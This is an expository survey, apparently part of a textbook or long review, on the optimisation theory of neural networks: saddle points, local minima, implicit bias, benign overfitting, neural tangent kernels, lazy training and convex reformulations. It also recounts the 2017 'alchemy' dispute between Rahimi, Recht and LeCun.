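Yann LeCun of New York University belonged to that minority. In a 2007 talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, he complained that his colleagues treated convexity as a virtue in itself. He said learning theory had essentially never moved beyond convex models, just as control theory had not really moved beyond linear systems. Both claims are slightly exaggerated. Lyapunov's method also works for nonlinear systems, although nobody has a general recipe for finding the certificate, and some generalisation bounds do not need convexity. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) acknowledge such bounds for neural networks but do not consider them tight.

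LeCun's main argument was about model size. Kernel machines can approximate any function, but the theorems that prove this put no limit on the machine's size. A tree of N − 1 XOR gates computes the parity of N bits, whereas a standard two-layer circuit needs exponentially many gates. If vision and speech also need many layers, a convex model for them may be too large to build. Engineers in speech and handwriting recognition had already adopted non-convex models because they worked better.

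LeCun's most striking evidence came from photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. Half the toys appeared in the training images and the other half in the test images. In the "jittered-cluttered" version, the toys varied in position, size, angle, brightness and contrast, and stood in front of cluttered backgrounds. This version also had a sixth category of images with only background. He compared a support vector machine on the raw pixels with a convolutional network, whose layers apply the same small trainable filters at every position in the image and then pool neighbouring results.

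| Method | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 7.8% |
| Support vector machine on the network's features | 5.9% |

For the third row, LeCun removed the network's last layer after training and gave its 100 features to a support vector machine. Bengio and LeCun report 7.2% for the network alone, which they say took about half as much computing to train as the first support vector machine and about one-fiftieth as much to classify a new image. They attribute the 43.3% to the Gaussian kernel, which compares a whole image with stored training images when most of the pixels are background.

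Both support vector machines solved a convex problem with the same guarantee, so the sevenfold difference between their error rates comes from the features, as in Recht's test on CIFAR-10. But comparing the kernel with the network does not isolate the effect of convexity, because the network's filters build in the assumption that a toy remains the same toy when it moves, and the kernel on raw pixels did not. On handwritten digits that were already centred and scaled to one size, the Gaussian kernel had an error of 1.4% and an ordinary two-layer network 1.6%.

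LeCun described the loss surface of a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output as non-convex and ill-conditioned, with saddle points and flat spots. In his experience, gradient descent was least reliable when a network had just enough units for its task. He recommended making networks much larger than necessary and regularising them, because large networks gave consistent results from run to run and many of their local minima seemed equivalent, though he had no proof of this. Bengio and LeCun add that deep networks without the convolutional structure often got stuck when training started from random weights. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues partly remedied this in 2006 by training each layer to reconstruct its own input before training the whole network.

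### Linear networks have saddles but no bad minima

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. It can compute only linear functions, but its objective is not convex, which makes it a test case for LeCun's impression about local minima. The smallest such network has the objective (uv − 1)², which has no bad local minima because its gradient is zero only at the global minima and at a saddle point at the origin.

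In 1989, Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that, for a class of linear networks with one hidden layer, every local minimum of the squared error is global and every other point of zero gradient is a saddle point. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for any depth and any layer widths, under mild conditions on the data. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result about local minima to every differentiable convex loss, if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input layer or the output layer. This result can fail for convex losses that have corners, as the hinge loss does.

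The absence of bad minima does not guarantee that gradient descent finds a good one. On (uv − 1)², gradient descent started exactly on the line u = −v, such as at (1, −1), goes to the saddle point, where the loss is 1. From (1, −0.999999), with step size 0.1, the loss also falls from 4 to about 1 within ten steps, then stays there for more than 50. Someone watching only the loss might stop at step 40 and report a local minimum. Meanwhile, the sum u + v grows from one millionth by about 20% per step, and after about 75 steps the loss drops below one half on its way to 0.

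Kawaguchi also proved that deeper linear networks have saddle points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, such as the origin for u·v·r·x. Gradient descent leaves these points much more slowly. If every weight starts at 0.001 and the steps are very small, the loss falls below one half after a time (the number of steps times the step size) of about 3.2 for the two-layer product and about 500 for the three-layer one.

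### Strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the whole course of training for two-layer linear networks from certain starting weights. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each pairing a combination of inputs with a combination of outputs. A pattern's strength s measures how closely the two combinations vary together in the training data. They assumed uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights that do not mix the patterns.

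Each pattern then has two weights of its own, a and b, and gradient descent on them minimises ½(s − ab)², which is the two-weight example again with target s. If a and b start equal, their product z = ab follows

dz/dt = 2z(s − z),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. While z is small it grows exponentially at rate 2s, and later it levels off at s. The time until the network has half learned the pattern is

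ln(s/z₀ − 1)/(2s),

where z₀ is the starting value of z. With z₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 is half learned at time 0.46 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. At time 0.46 the weaker pattern has reached only 0.0025, so the loss falls, stays nearly flat for a while and then falls again.

A single layer of weights trained on the same data would learn every pattern at the same relative rate, whatever its strength, so this order would not appear. Its objective is convex, and the relative error of each pattern shrinks like e^(−t), falling to half at time 0.69. When two weights are multiplied together, the learning speed depends on the pattern's strength.

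In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights came close to the formula. So did a nonlinear network on the same task, mapping 32 inputs to 1,000 features generated from a tree of categories, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task. They also found that the theory can guide the choice of starting weights. If the starting matrices are random orthogonal ones, which preserve lengths, the learning time of a linear network does not grow with its depth. The usual Gaussian starting weights lack this property. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count deep linear networks among the solvable cases on which such a theory can build. They expect the theory to predict average behaviour accurately rather than provide worst-case bounds.

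### Are bad minima rare in large networks?

Researchers turned to statistical physics to study nonlinear networks. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued that saddle points, not bad local minima, are the main obstacle in high dimensions. A point of zero gradient is a minimum only if the objective curves upwards in every direction. If the sign of each curvature were an independent coin toss, one such point in 1,024 would be a minimum in ten dimensions, and about one in 10³⁰ in a hundred.

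The argument uses a 2007 result by Alan Bray and David Dean about random Gaussian functions. At points of zero gradient with a high value, many of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. At lower values the eigenvalues all shift upwards, until near the global minimum all of them are positive. Almost all local minima therefore have values close to the global minimum. Dauphin and colleagues tested whether networks behave the same way by searching for points of zero gradient in small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. As predicted, the points with higher error had a larger share of negative eigenvalues. Many eigenvalues were also close to zero, so the points lay on plateaus, where gradient descent slows down and can seem to have reached a minimum.

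Dauphin and colleagues used Newton's method to search for critical points, because it is attracted to saddle points. The method divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the corresponding eigenvalue, so a negative eigenvalue reverses the direction of the step. For example, (uv − 1)² has a saddle point at (0, 0). From (0.1, 0.1), gradient descent with step size 0.1 moves away from the saddle to about (0.12, 0.12), while a Newton step lands almost on it, at about (−0.002, −0.002). Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the eigenvalue's absolute value instead, which keeps the rescaling but moves downhill.

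Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the resemblance to random functions from the network itself. They studied ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative numbers by zero. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. An active path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, and the other paths contribute nothing. To make this sum tractable they assumed the following:

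- Each path has its own input, drawn independently from a normal distribution. In a real network, one input feeds many paths.
- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. In a real network, the input and the weights decide which paths are active.
- A few distinct weights, spread almost evenly over the network, can stand in for all of them.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

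The loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. For a large network, the points of zero gradient with the lowest losses lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band falls exponentially with the network's size. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent ends in this band. In their experiments, large networks rarely reached bad minima, and most of the minima they reached gave similar test errors. The group saw little point in searching for the global minimum, since it often fits the training data too closely to do well on new data.

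In *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous asked whether some of the assumptions in the spin-glass analysis, which they had called possibly unrealistic, could be dropped. Kawaguchi pointed out that the simplified loss no longer contains the targets, so its landscape is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. He dropped most of the assumptions but still treated the activity of the paths as random and independent of the inputs and weights. Averaging over that randomness turns the network into a deep linear one, so his result for nonlinear networks reduces to the linear theorem. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the spin-glass calculation beyond ReLU networks and described the original assumptions as very strong. The experiments are better evidence for LeCun's impression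 than the derivation is, but only for the networks tested.

### Leaving a saddle, and how long it takes

In 2016 Jason Lee, Max Simchowitz, Michael Jordan and Recht proved a theorem without assuming a random landscape. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the step size is below 1/L, and the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, then gradient descent converges to a strict saddle (one whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue) with probability zero.

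Near a saddle, gradient descent behaves like a linear dynamical system with matrix I − ηH, where η is the step size and H the Hessian. Each step multiplies the component along a direction with eigenvalue −2 by 1 + 2η. Gradient descent can converge to the saddle only from starting points with no component in directions with negative eigenvalues, and these points form a surface with zero volume. Further away the surface may curve, but because the step size is below 1/L, gradient descent cannot move a set of positive volume into it. For (uv − 1)², the surface is the line u = −v.

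The theorem does not cover some saddles, such as the one at the origin of u·v·r·x. It also does not rule out convergence to a bad local minimum or limit how long gradient descent takes. In 2017, Simon Du and colleagues built a smooth function on which that time grows exponentially with the dimension, even from ordinary random starts. On this function, gradient descent passes close to a series of saddles, one for each dimension. While it is near one saddle, the coordinate that should carry it away from the next one shrinks, so each escape takes longer than the one before by a constant factor. If that factor were 2, the tenth escape would take 512 times as long as the first.

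On such functions, gradient descent escapes strict saddles in polynomial time if it adds a little noise when the gradient is small. Training on randomly chosen examples also adds noise, though not necessarily in a direction that leads away from the saddle. The result of Du and colleagues shows that the 2016 theorem cannot imply a useful time bound. Because they designed their function to make gradient descent slow, it does not show that such a series of saddles occurs when training real networks.

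### Bad minima in ReLU networks

A single ReLU unit is enough to produce a bad minimum. The model v·max(0, u·x) can be trained on the usual example, with input 1 and target 1. When u is negative, the output is 0, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. Small changes to u and v leave the loss unchanged, so every point in this half of the plane is a local minimum, although not a strict one. The 2016 theorem does not rule out convergence to these points, because they are not strict saddles. Adding units makes this failure less likely. With ten hidden units and random signs, the chance that u starts negative in all of them is 1 in 1,024.

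Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found less obvious cases in 2017. They trained a sum of k ReLU units on normally distributed inputs to match a target of the same form, so a perfect fit existed. The target's weight vectors were perpendicular and had length 1. Safran and Shamir showed, with a computer-assisted proof, that the squared error still has bad local minima for every k from 6 to 20, even when the input dimension is arbitrarily large. In experiments, gradient descent often ended in such minima, and more often as k grew.

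In Safran and Shamir's experiments, bad minima became much rarer when the trained network had slightly more units than the target. This fits LeCun's advice to use larger networks than the task requires. Their proof rules out any general theorem that ReLU networks have no bad minima, so a guarantee has to add some condition, for example on the network's width or starting weights.

### The alchemy dispute

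In December 2017 Rahimi and Recht received an award at the NIPS conference for a ten-year-old paper on random features. The method chooses features at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the weights applied to them, which is a convex problem. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017), meaning that its methods worked but few people could explain why.

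One of his examples was a two-layer linear network on which gradient descent failed to settle at a minimum. The function it had to learn was badly conditioned, meaning that some patterns were up to 10²⁰ times weaker than others. A colleague objected that this was extreme. Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), published after the talk, that a factor of 10⁵ gives similar behaviour.

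Saxe and colleagues' solution suggests why. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a logarithmic factor. A pattern 10⁵ times weaker takes roughly 10⁵ times as long, although a single linear layer would learn both at the same speed. This is consistent with Kawaguchi's theorem, which rules out bad local minima but does not limit how long training takes. The weak pattern contributes only about 10⁻¹⁰ as much to the squared error as the strong one, so whether the delay matters depends on the task.

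The addendum also corrects another of the talk's examples, in which a small change in rounding made a training run fail. The run failed because of a software bug in which the new rounding turned one of Adam's settings from 0.999 into 1, causing division by zero. Two other examples remained valid, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions.

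LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics, and that theorists rarely take up a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He considered the criticism dangerous because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that neural networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that they are somewhere else. LeCun also wanted better theory, and told Rahimi to work on it instead of complaining.

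Rahimi and Recht explained in their addendum that by rigour they meant mainly better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists use to isolate a cause. They had not asked anyone to go back to convex methods, and they did not want invention to slow down. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches were important. He said the problem was one of teaching, because newcomers saw whole models that worked but not the simple experiments and theorems that would let them build their own.

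Their more serious point in the addendum was that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can fit it. Success on these networks may therefore be weak evidence about gradient descent in general, and a better optimiser can even give worse test results on them. Recht suspected in 2018 that the belief that gradient descent avoids saddle points came from the same selection, since people seldom hear about the networks that got stuck. Successful runs alone cannot show how likely the next design is to train, though LeCun's record of successes is a good reason to keep trying, and the selection does no harm to an engineer who needs only one working network.

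## Networks analysed as linear models, 2017 to 2022

Before the alchemy speech, Recht had helped run a controlled experiment of the kind he and Rahimi called for. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio, Recht and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, so none of the usual generalisation bounds could explain why the same networks do well on new photographs when the labels are right. Over the next few years, many theorists went back to linear models, which they could solve exactly and which show some of the same behaviour.

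### Fitting random labels

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels and kept the network, the optimiser and the step sizes as they were. These runs had no regularisation:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
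| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that carried over to new images. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, and 91.2% with two common regularisers.

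For random labels, the Inception network has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90%. A bound that depends only on the class of models and the images has to allow for that gap. It gives the same value for the true labels, where the actual gap was 14%. Three standard quantities have this defect:

- Rademacher complexity is the average, over random labels of +1 and −1, of the best agreement that any model in the class can reach with them. For these networks it is close to 1, its maximum. A bound that adds it to the training error is useless, since no error rate exceeds 1.
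- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it exceeds the number of training examples, the bound is again trivial.
- Uniform stability limits how much the loss of a trained model can change when one training example changes. It is a worst case over all labels, so it cannot distinguish true labels from random ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any numerical labels on any n distinct inputs of dimension d. The proof picks a direction along which all the inputs have different positions and puts one hidden unit's threshold just before each position. Each unit outputs 0 for every input before its threshold. One can therefore set the output weights in order, fitting each example without changing the predictions for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, about 100,000 weights would be enough to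 fit one number per image.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why supposing that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class does not solve the puzzle. If the part it reaches were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels. With random labels, the test error must be high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was nearly zero. A useful bound therefore has to depend on the labels, for instance through the particular solution that training finds.

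### The shortest solution in least squares

Linear models can also fit random labels once they have at least as many features as examples. Let the rows of a matrix X be the n training inputs, with d features each, and let y be the targets. If d ≥ n and no row is a linear combination of the others, the equation Xw = y has a solution w for every y, and infinitely many if d > n. Each solution interpolates the data, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, including any noise.

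All these solutions are global minima of the squared error, and the objective has the same curvature at each of them. Convexity gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Gradient descent from w = 0 nevertheless always ends at the same one:

1. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Starting from 0, the weights therefore remain such a sum, so w = Xᵀa for some list a with one number per example.
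2. At the end Xw = y, and so XXᵀa = y. Since XXᵀ is invertible, the only possibility is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.
3. Any other solution has the form w + v with Xv = 0. Then v·w = v·Xᵀa = (Xv)·a = 0, and ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². Gradient descent has found the shortest solution.

The objective (a + b − 1)² from the first section is minimised at every point on the line a + b = 1. Each step of gradient descent moves along the direction (1, 1), so descent from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), the point on the line closest to the origin, while descent from (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5). Theorists call the selection of the shortest solution from (0, 0) an implicit bias of the algorithm, because the objective has no term that favours short solutions.

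The matrix XXᵀ contains only dot products of inputs, so the same calculation works with kernels. Zhang and colleagues used the kernel version to interpolate the handwritten digits of MNIST in under three minutes, with a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error but also lengthened the solution, from about 220 to 390. Adding regularisation improved neither result. They concluded that the shortness of the solution was only a small part of the explanation for low test error, though lengths in different feature spaces are hard to compare.

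### When interpolation is harmless

Textbooks warn against interpolation because a model that has fitted the noise should predict badly, and it does when the numbers of features and examples are about equal. Suppose there are n = 100 examples whose d features are independent standard normal variables, and the target is w*·x plus noise of variance 1, where w* has length 1. For d < n − 1, the average squared error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is exactly d/(n − d − 1). For d > n + 1, it is the sum of n/(d − n − 1) from the noise and 1 − n/d from the part of w* that the data do not determine.

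| Features | Error from fitting noise | Error from missing signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With 100 features, the only interpolating solution has to fit the noise, even if that takes very large weights. Adding features allows interpolating solutions with a smaller norm. In many problems the test error first falls as a model gains the features it needs, then rises to a peak near d = n, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent in 2018. In the table, the second descent only brings the total extra error down to 1.00 at 10,000 features, the same as always predicting 0.

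The second descent helps if the important features are larger than the rest. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fit several functions with Legendre polynomials, a family with one polynomial for each degree. The polynomial of degree 10 has an average square 21 times smaller than that of the constant polynomial, so it needs a coefficient about 4.6 times larger to contribute as much. The shortest solution therefore fits as much as possible with low degrees and uses high degrees mostly for the noise. In these tests, the number of polynomials mattered a great deal below the peak and very little far above it.

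Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the shortest interpolating solution predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For each k, they define two effective ranks of what remains after the k largest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

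If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If a few directions dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds an error of

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples, and n/R_{k*} is the error caused by noise that the model stores in the other directions. The upper bound also includes a term for distortion of the signal, which is small if r₀ is small compared with n.

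With 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001, k* = 10 and R_{k*} is a million, so the noise adds an error of about 0.011σ². The part of each input in the million weak directions has a squared length of about 10 and is almost perpendicular to the same part of every other input. The model can therefore use this part to fit the noise in that example's target. A new input is almost perpendicular to all these parts, so the noise fitted this way hardly affects its prediction. In the ten strong directions, the model behaves like ridge regression with a small penalty, which shrinks the weights by about 1%.

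Interpolation is thus harmless only if the unimportant directions far outnumber the examples, and even then the conditions can be narrow. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, Bartlett and colleagues consider variances that fall like 1/(k^α (log k)^β) and show that interpolation is harmless exactly when α = 1 and β > 1. Many more patterns of variance are harmless if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Their theorem also assumes that the inputs are combinations of independent components without heavy tails.

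*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended the conditions to solutions that minimize a norm other than Euclidean length. The data distribution can matter more for these solutions. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights can behave very differently on Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

### Logistic loss and the drift towards the largest margin

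Networks that classify usually minimise the logistic loss, or its version for several classes, instead of squared error. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, this loss has no minimum, like the earlier example log(1 + e^(−w)). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights still settle on a direction. After t steps,

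w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ is the solution of the support vector machine without a threshold. Gradient descent therefore drifts towards the boundary with the largest margin.

Because the loss has an exponential tail, an example with y(w·x) = m contributes a term of size about e^(−m) to the gradient. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. In the long run the weights are a linear combination of those examples, as in a support vector machine.

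For the two examples that the perceptron learned earlier, a positive one at (1, 3) and a negative one at (−1, 2), ŵ is (1, 0) and the largest margin is 1. With step size 0.1, the weights after many steps are about (log t − 1.63, 0.08). After 1,000 steps the total loss is about 0.01 and the margin is 0.969. After a million steps the loss has fallen a thousandfold, to about 0.00001, but the margin has risen only to 0.987. In general, the loss falls like 1/t, while the gap between the margin and its limit shrinks like 1/log t.

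Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow drift helps explain why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. The limit depends on the optimiser, and Adam need not approach the same boundary. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient brings the rate to log t/√t for the exponential loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard margin bounds then yield a guarantee about new data. The random-label experiment does not rule out such a bound, because the margin depends on the labels.

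### The linearised network and its kernel

In all these results the features are fixed. To apply them to a network with several trained layers, one can replace the network f(w, x) with its first-order approximation around the initial parameters w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

This is the linearised network. Its features are the components of the gradient ∇f(w₀, x), which may depend on x in a complicated way, but the network is linear in its parameters, so its squared error is convex in them.

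How closely the real network follows this approximation depends on a matrix. To derive it, let e be the list of errors f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ on the training examples, let the objective be half the sum of their squares, and let the gradient descent steps be very small.

1. The parameters move at the rate dw/dt = −(e₁∇f(w, x₁) + … + eₙ∇f(w, xₙ)).
2. The prediction for example i changes at the rate ∇f(w, xᵢ)·dw/dt.
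3. Inserting the first formula into the second gives de/dt = −Ke, where K is the matrix with entries Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(w, xᵢ)·∇f(w, xⱼ).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave K its name. The equation de/dt = −Ke is exact for any network with a gradient, but K generally changes as w moves. Suppose its smallest eigenvalue never falls below some λ > 0. Then

d‖e‖²/dt = −2eᵀKe ≤ −2λ‖e‖², and so ‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−2λt)‖e(0)‖².

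The training error falls exponentially to zero, although the objective is not convex, because the squared length of the objective's gradient, eᵀKe, is at least 2λ times the objective. Fazel and colleagues used an inequality of the same form for the linear quadratic regulator.

The remaining step is to show that the eigenvalue stays positive. Jacot and colleagues divided each layer's output by the square root of the width of the layer before it. They proved that as all hidden layers become infinitely wide, K tends to a matrix that does not depend on the random starting weights and does not change during training. The error along each eigenvector of K then shrinks at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, which is an argument for stopping training before it fits the noise.

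In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Póczos and colleagues proved a version for finite width. Their network has one layer of m trained ReLU units. It adds their outputs with fixed random signs and divides the sum by √m. If every unit stays near its starting weights, few units switch between active and inactive on any training example, so K hardly changes and its smallest eigenvalue stays positive. As long as that holds, the training error falls exponentially, which limits how far each unit's weights can move. In a wide network, each unit needs to contribute only a little, so its weights stay close enough to their starting values for the argument to hold throughout training.

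The required width is of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where n is the number of training examples, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For inputs of length 1, λ₀ is at most ½, so 1,000 examples require more than 10¹⁹ hidden units, ignoring a constant factor. Du and colleagues used simple estimates and expected that finer ones would reduce the required width.

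The theorem holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, which agrees with the observation of Zhang and colleagues that optimisation stays easy when labels are random. Because it covers random labels, the theorem implies nothing about performance on new data unless one also studies the kernel's inductive bias.

### Lazy training in a network with two weights

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called training lazy if the model stays close to its linearisation until the end. They attributed laziness to the scale of the model more than to its width. Their test compares how fast the error falls with how fast the gradient of the model changes. For squared error, training is lazy if

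(initial error) × (size of the second derivative)/(size of the gradient)²

is far below 1.

The model u·v·x illustrates this with only two parameters. Take one example with input 1 and target 2. The gradient of the output is (v, u), so the kernel is the single number u² + v², and the second derivative has size 1. Two starting points with output 1 lead to very different training. Since u² − v² stays constant for very small steps, one can calculate where each run ends:

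| | Start at (10, 0.1) | Start at (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the test | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Kernel before and after training | 100.01 and 100.07 | 2 and 4 |
| End of training | (10.0015, 0.2000) | (1.414, 1.414) |
| End according to the linearised model | (10.0010, 0.2000) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Starting from (10, 0.1), the linear approximation is nearly exact. Starting from (1, 1), the kernel doubles during training, and the weights that solve the linearised problem give an output of 2.25 in the real model. Chizat and colleagues show that almost any model becomes lazy if one subtracts its initial output and multiplies the result by a large number. The convergence guarantee then applies, but the method has become linear.

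### How far real networks are from the linear picture

Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, both normally and in the lazy regime. The test accuracy of VGG-11 fell from 89.7% to 61.7% in the lazy regime, and that of a ResNet from 91.0% to 56.7%. One possible cause is that features changed much less in the lazy versions. Another is that the linearised problem, although convex, was so badly conditioned that gradient descent was too slow to solve it. The lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% accuracy on the training images. A linearised network that another group designed to avoid this problem reached 77.4% test accuracy, and a linear model on random image filters reached 84.2%.

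Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, isolated the effect of fixed features in a case they could solve. The inputs are d normally distributed numbers, the target is a quadratic function of them, and the network has N hidden units that square their inputs. Suppose the target depends on a single direction and N is half of d. For large d, the share of the target's variance that remains unexplained is:

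- almost 100% if only the output weights learn,
- 25% for the linearised network,
- 0% for the fully trained network.

Full training turns the units towards the directions that matter most, whereas the linearised network keeps its random initial directions. The gap between the two disappears for quadratic functions when there are at least as many units as inputs, although Ghorbani and colleagues expected it to persist for more complicated targets. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, so it compares what the three models can represent after training but does not show how many examples each needs.

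Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the effect of data. They trained a convolutional network and its kernels to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images. For n examples, the test error fell roughly like n^(−β):

| Model | β | Factor by which data must grow to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
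| Fully trained network | 0.307 | 10 |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 |
| Kernel of the finite network at its starting weights | 0.185 | 42 |

Predictions based on the kernels would overestimate how much data the network needs, and the overestimate would grow as the target error shrank. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, the step size or the optimiser within practical limits. They also found that, on a fixed training set, widening a network eventually raised its error towards the kernel's, as the infinite-width theorem implies it must. The proofs need a width far above the number of training examples, but most practical networks have a width far below it. The experiments covered a few image tasks, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for every data set.

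### Mean-field limits

Whether a very wide two-layer network is lazy depends on the factor that multiplies the sum of its hidden units' outputs. If there are m hidden units and the factor is 1/√m, the value of Chizat and colleagues' test tends to zero as m grows. With 1/m it does not, because each unit has so little influence that the units have to move a substantial distance to change the output. Chizat and colleagues also trained networks on data generated by a smaller network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. As m grew, the networks with the factor 1/m kept a test error close to zero, while those with 1/√m generalised poorly.

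The factor 1/m leads to a description that physicists call a mean-field limit, which records how the units are distributed over all possible weights instead of listing each unit's weights. The output is an average over that distribution and therefore linear in it, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. In the example with input 1 and target 1, the model u·v·x fits with weights (1, 1) and with weights (−1, −1), but their midpoint (0, 0) gives 0. If half the units have weights (1, 1) and the other half (−1, −1), the average output is still 1.

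Convexity in the distribution of units does not by itself prove that gradient descent succeeds, because gradient descent can only move units continuously. Chizat and Bach showed in 2018 that if the units start with enough variety and the process converges, it converges to a global minimum. The features can change during training, so the theorem covers the kind of learning that the kernel picture leaves out. However, it requires infinitely many units and does not bound the number of training steps. Du and colleagues add that the argument for ReLU units was only formal rather than rigorous.

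*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that infinitely wide networks outside the lazy regime can outperform those within it. According to Lavie and colleagues, initialization scale, step size and width together determine a network's regime. Simon and colleagues include both lazy and non-lazy infinite-width limits among the tools for a future theory.

### Exact convex reformulations

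The original problem can also be made convex without approximating the network or letting its width go to infinity. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, did this for two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty on the squared weights. Their construction uses the fact that on a finite training set a ReLU unit can be active in only a limited number of patterns:

1. List every pattern, that is, every set of training inputs for which some unit could be active.
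2. For each pattern, introduce one weight vector for units with a positive output weight and one for units with a negative output weight. Linear inequalities keep each vector consistent with its pattern.
3. With the patterns fixed, the network's predictions on the training inputs are linear in these vectors.
4. In a unit v·max(0, u·x), multiplying u and dividing v by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. At the cheapest split the penalty is proportional to |v|‖u‖, which is the length of the combined vector and therefore convex.

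If the network has enough hidden units (n + 1 always suffice), the convex problem has the same minimum value as the original, and its solution can be converted back into network weights. A duality gap can then certify that training has reached the global minimum.

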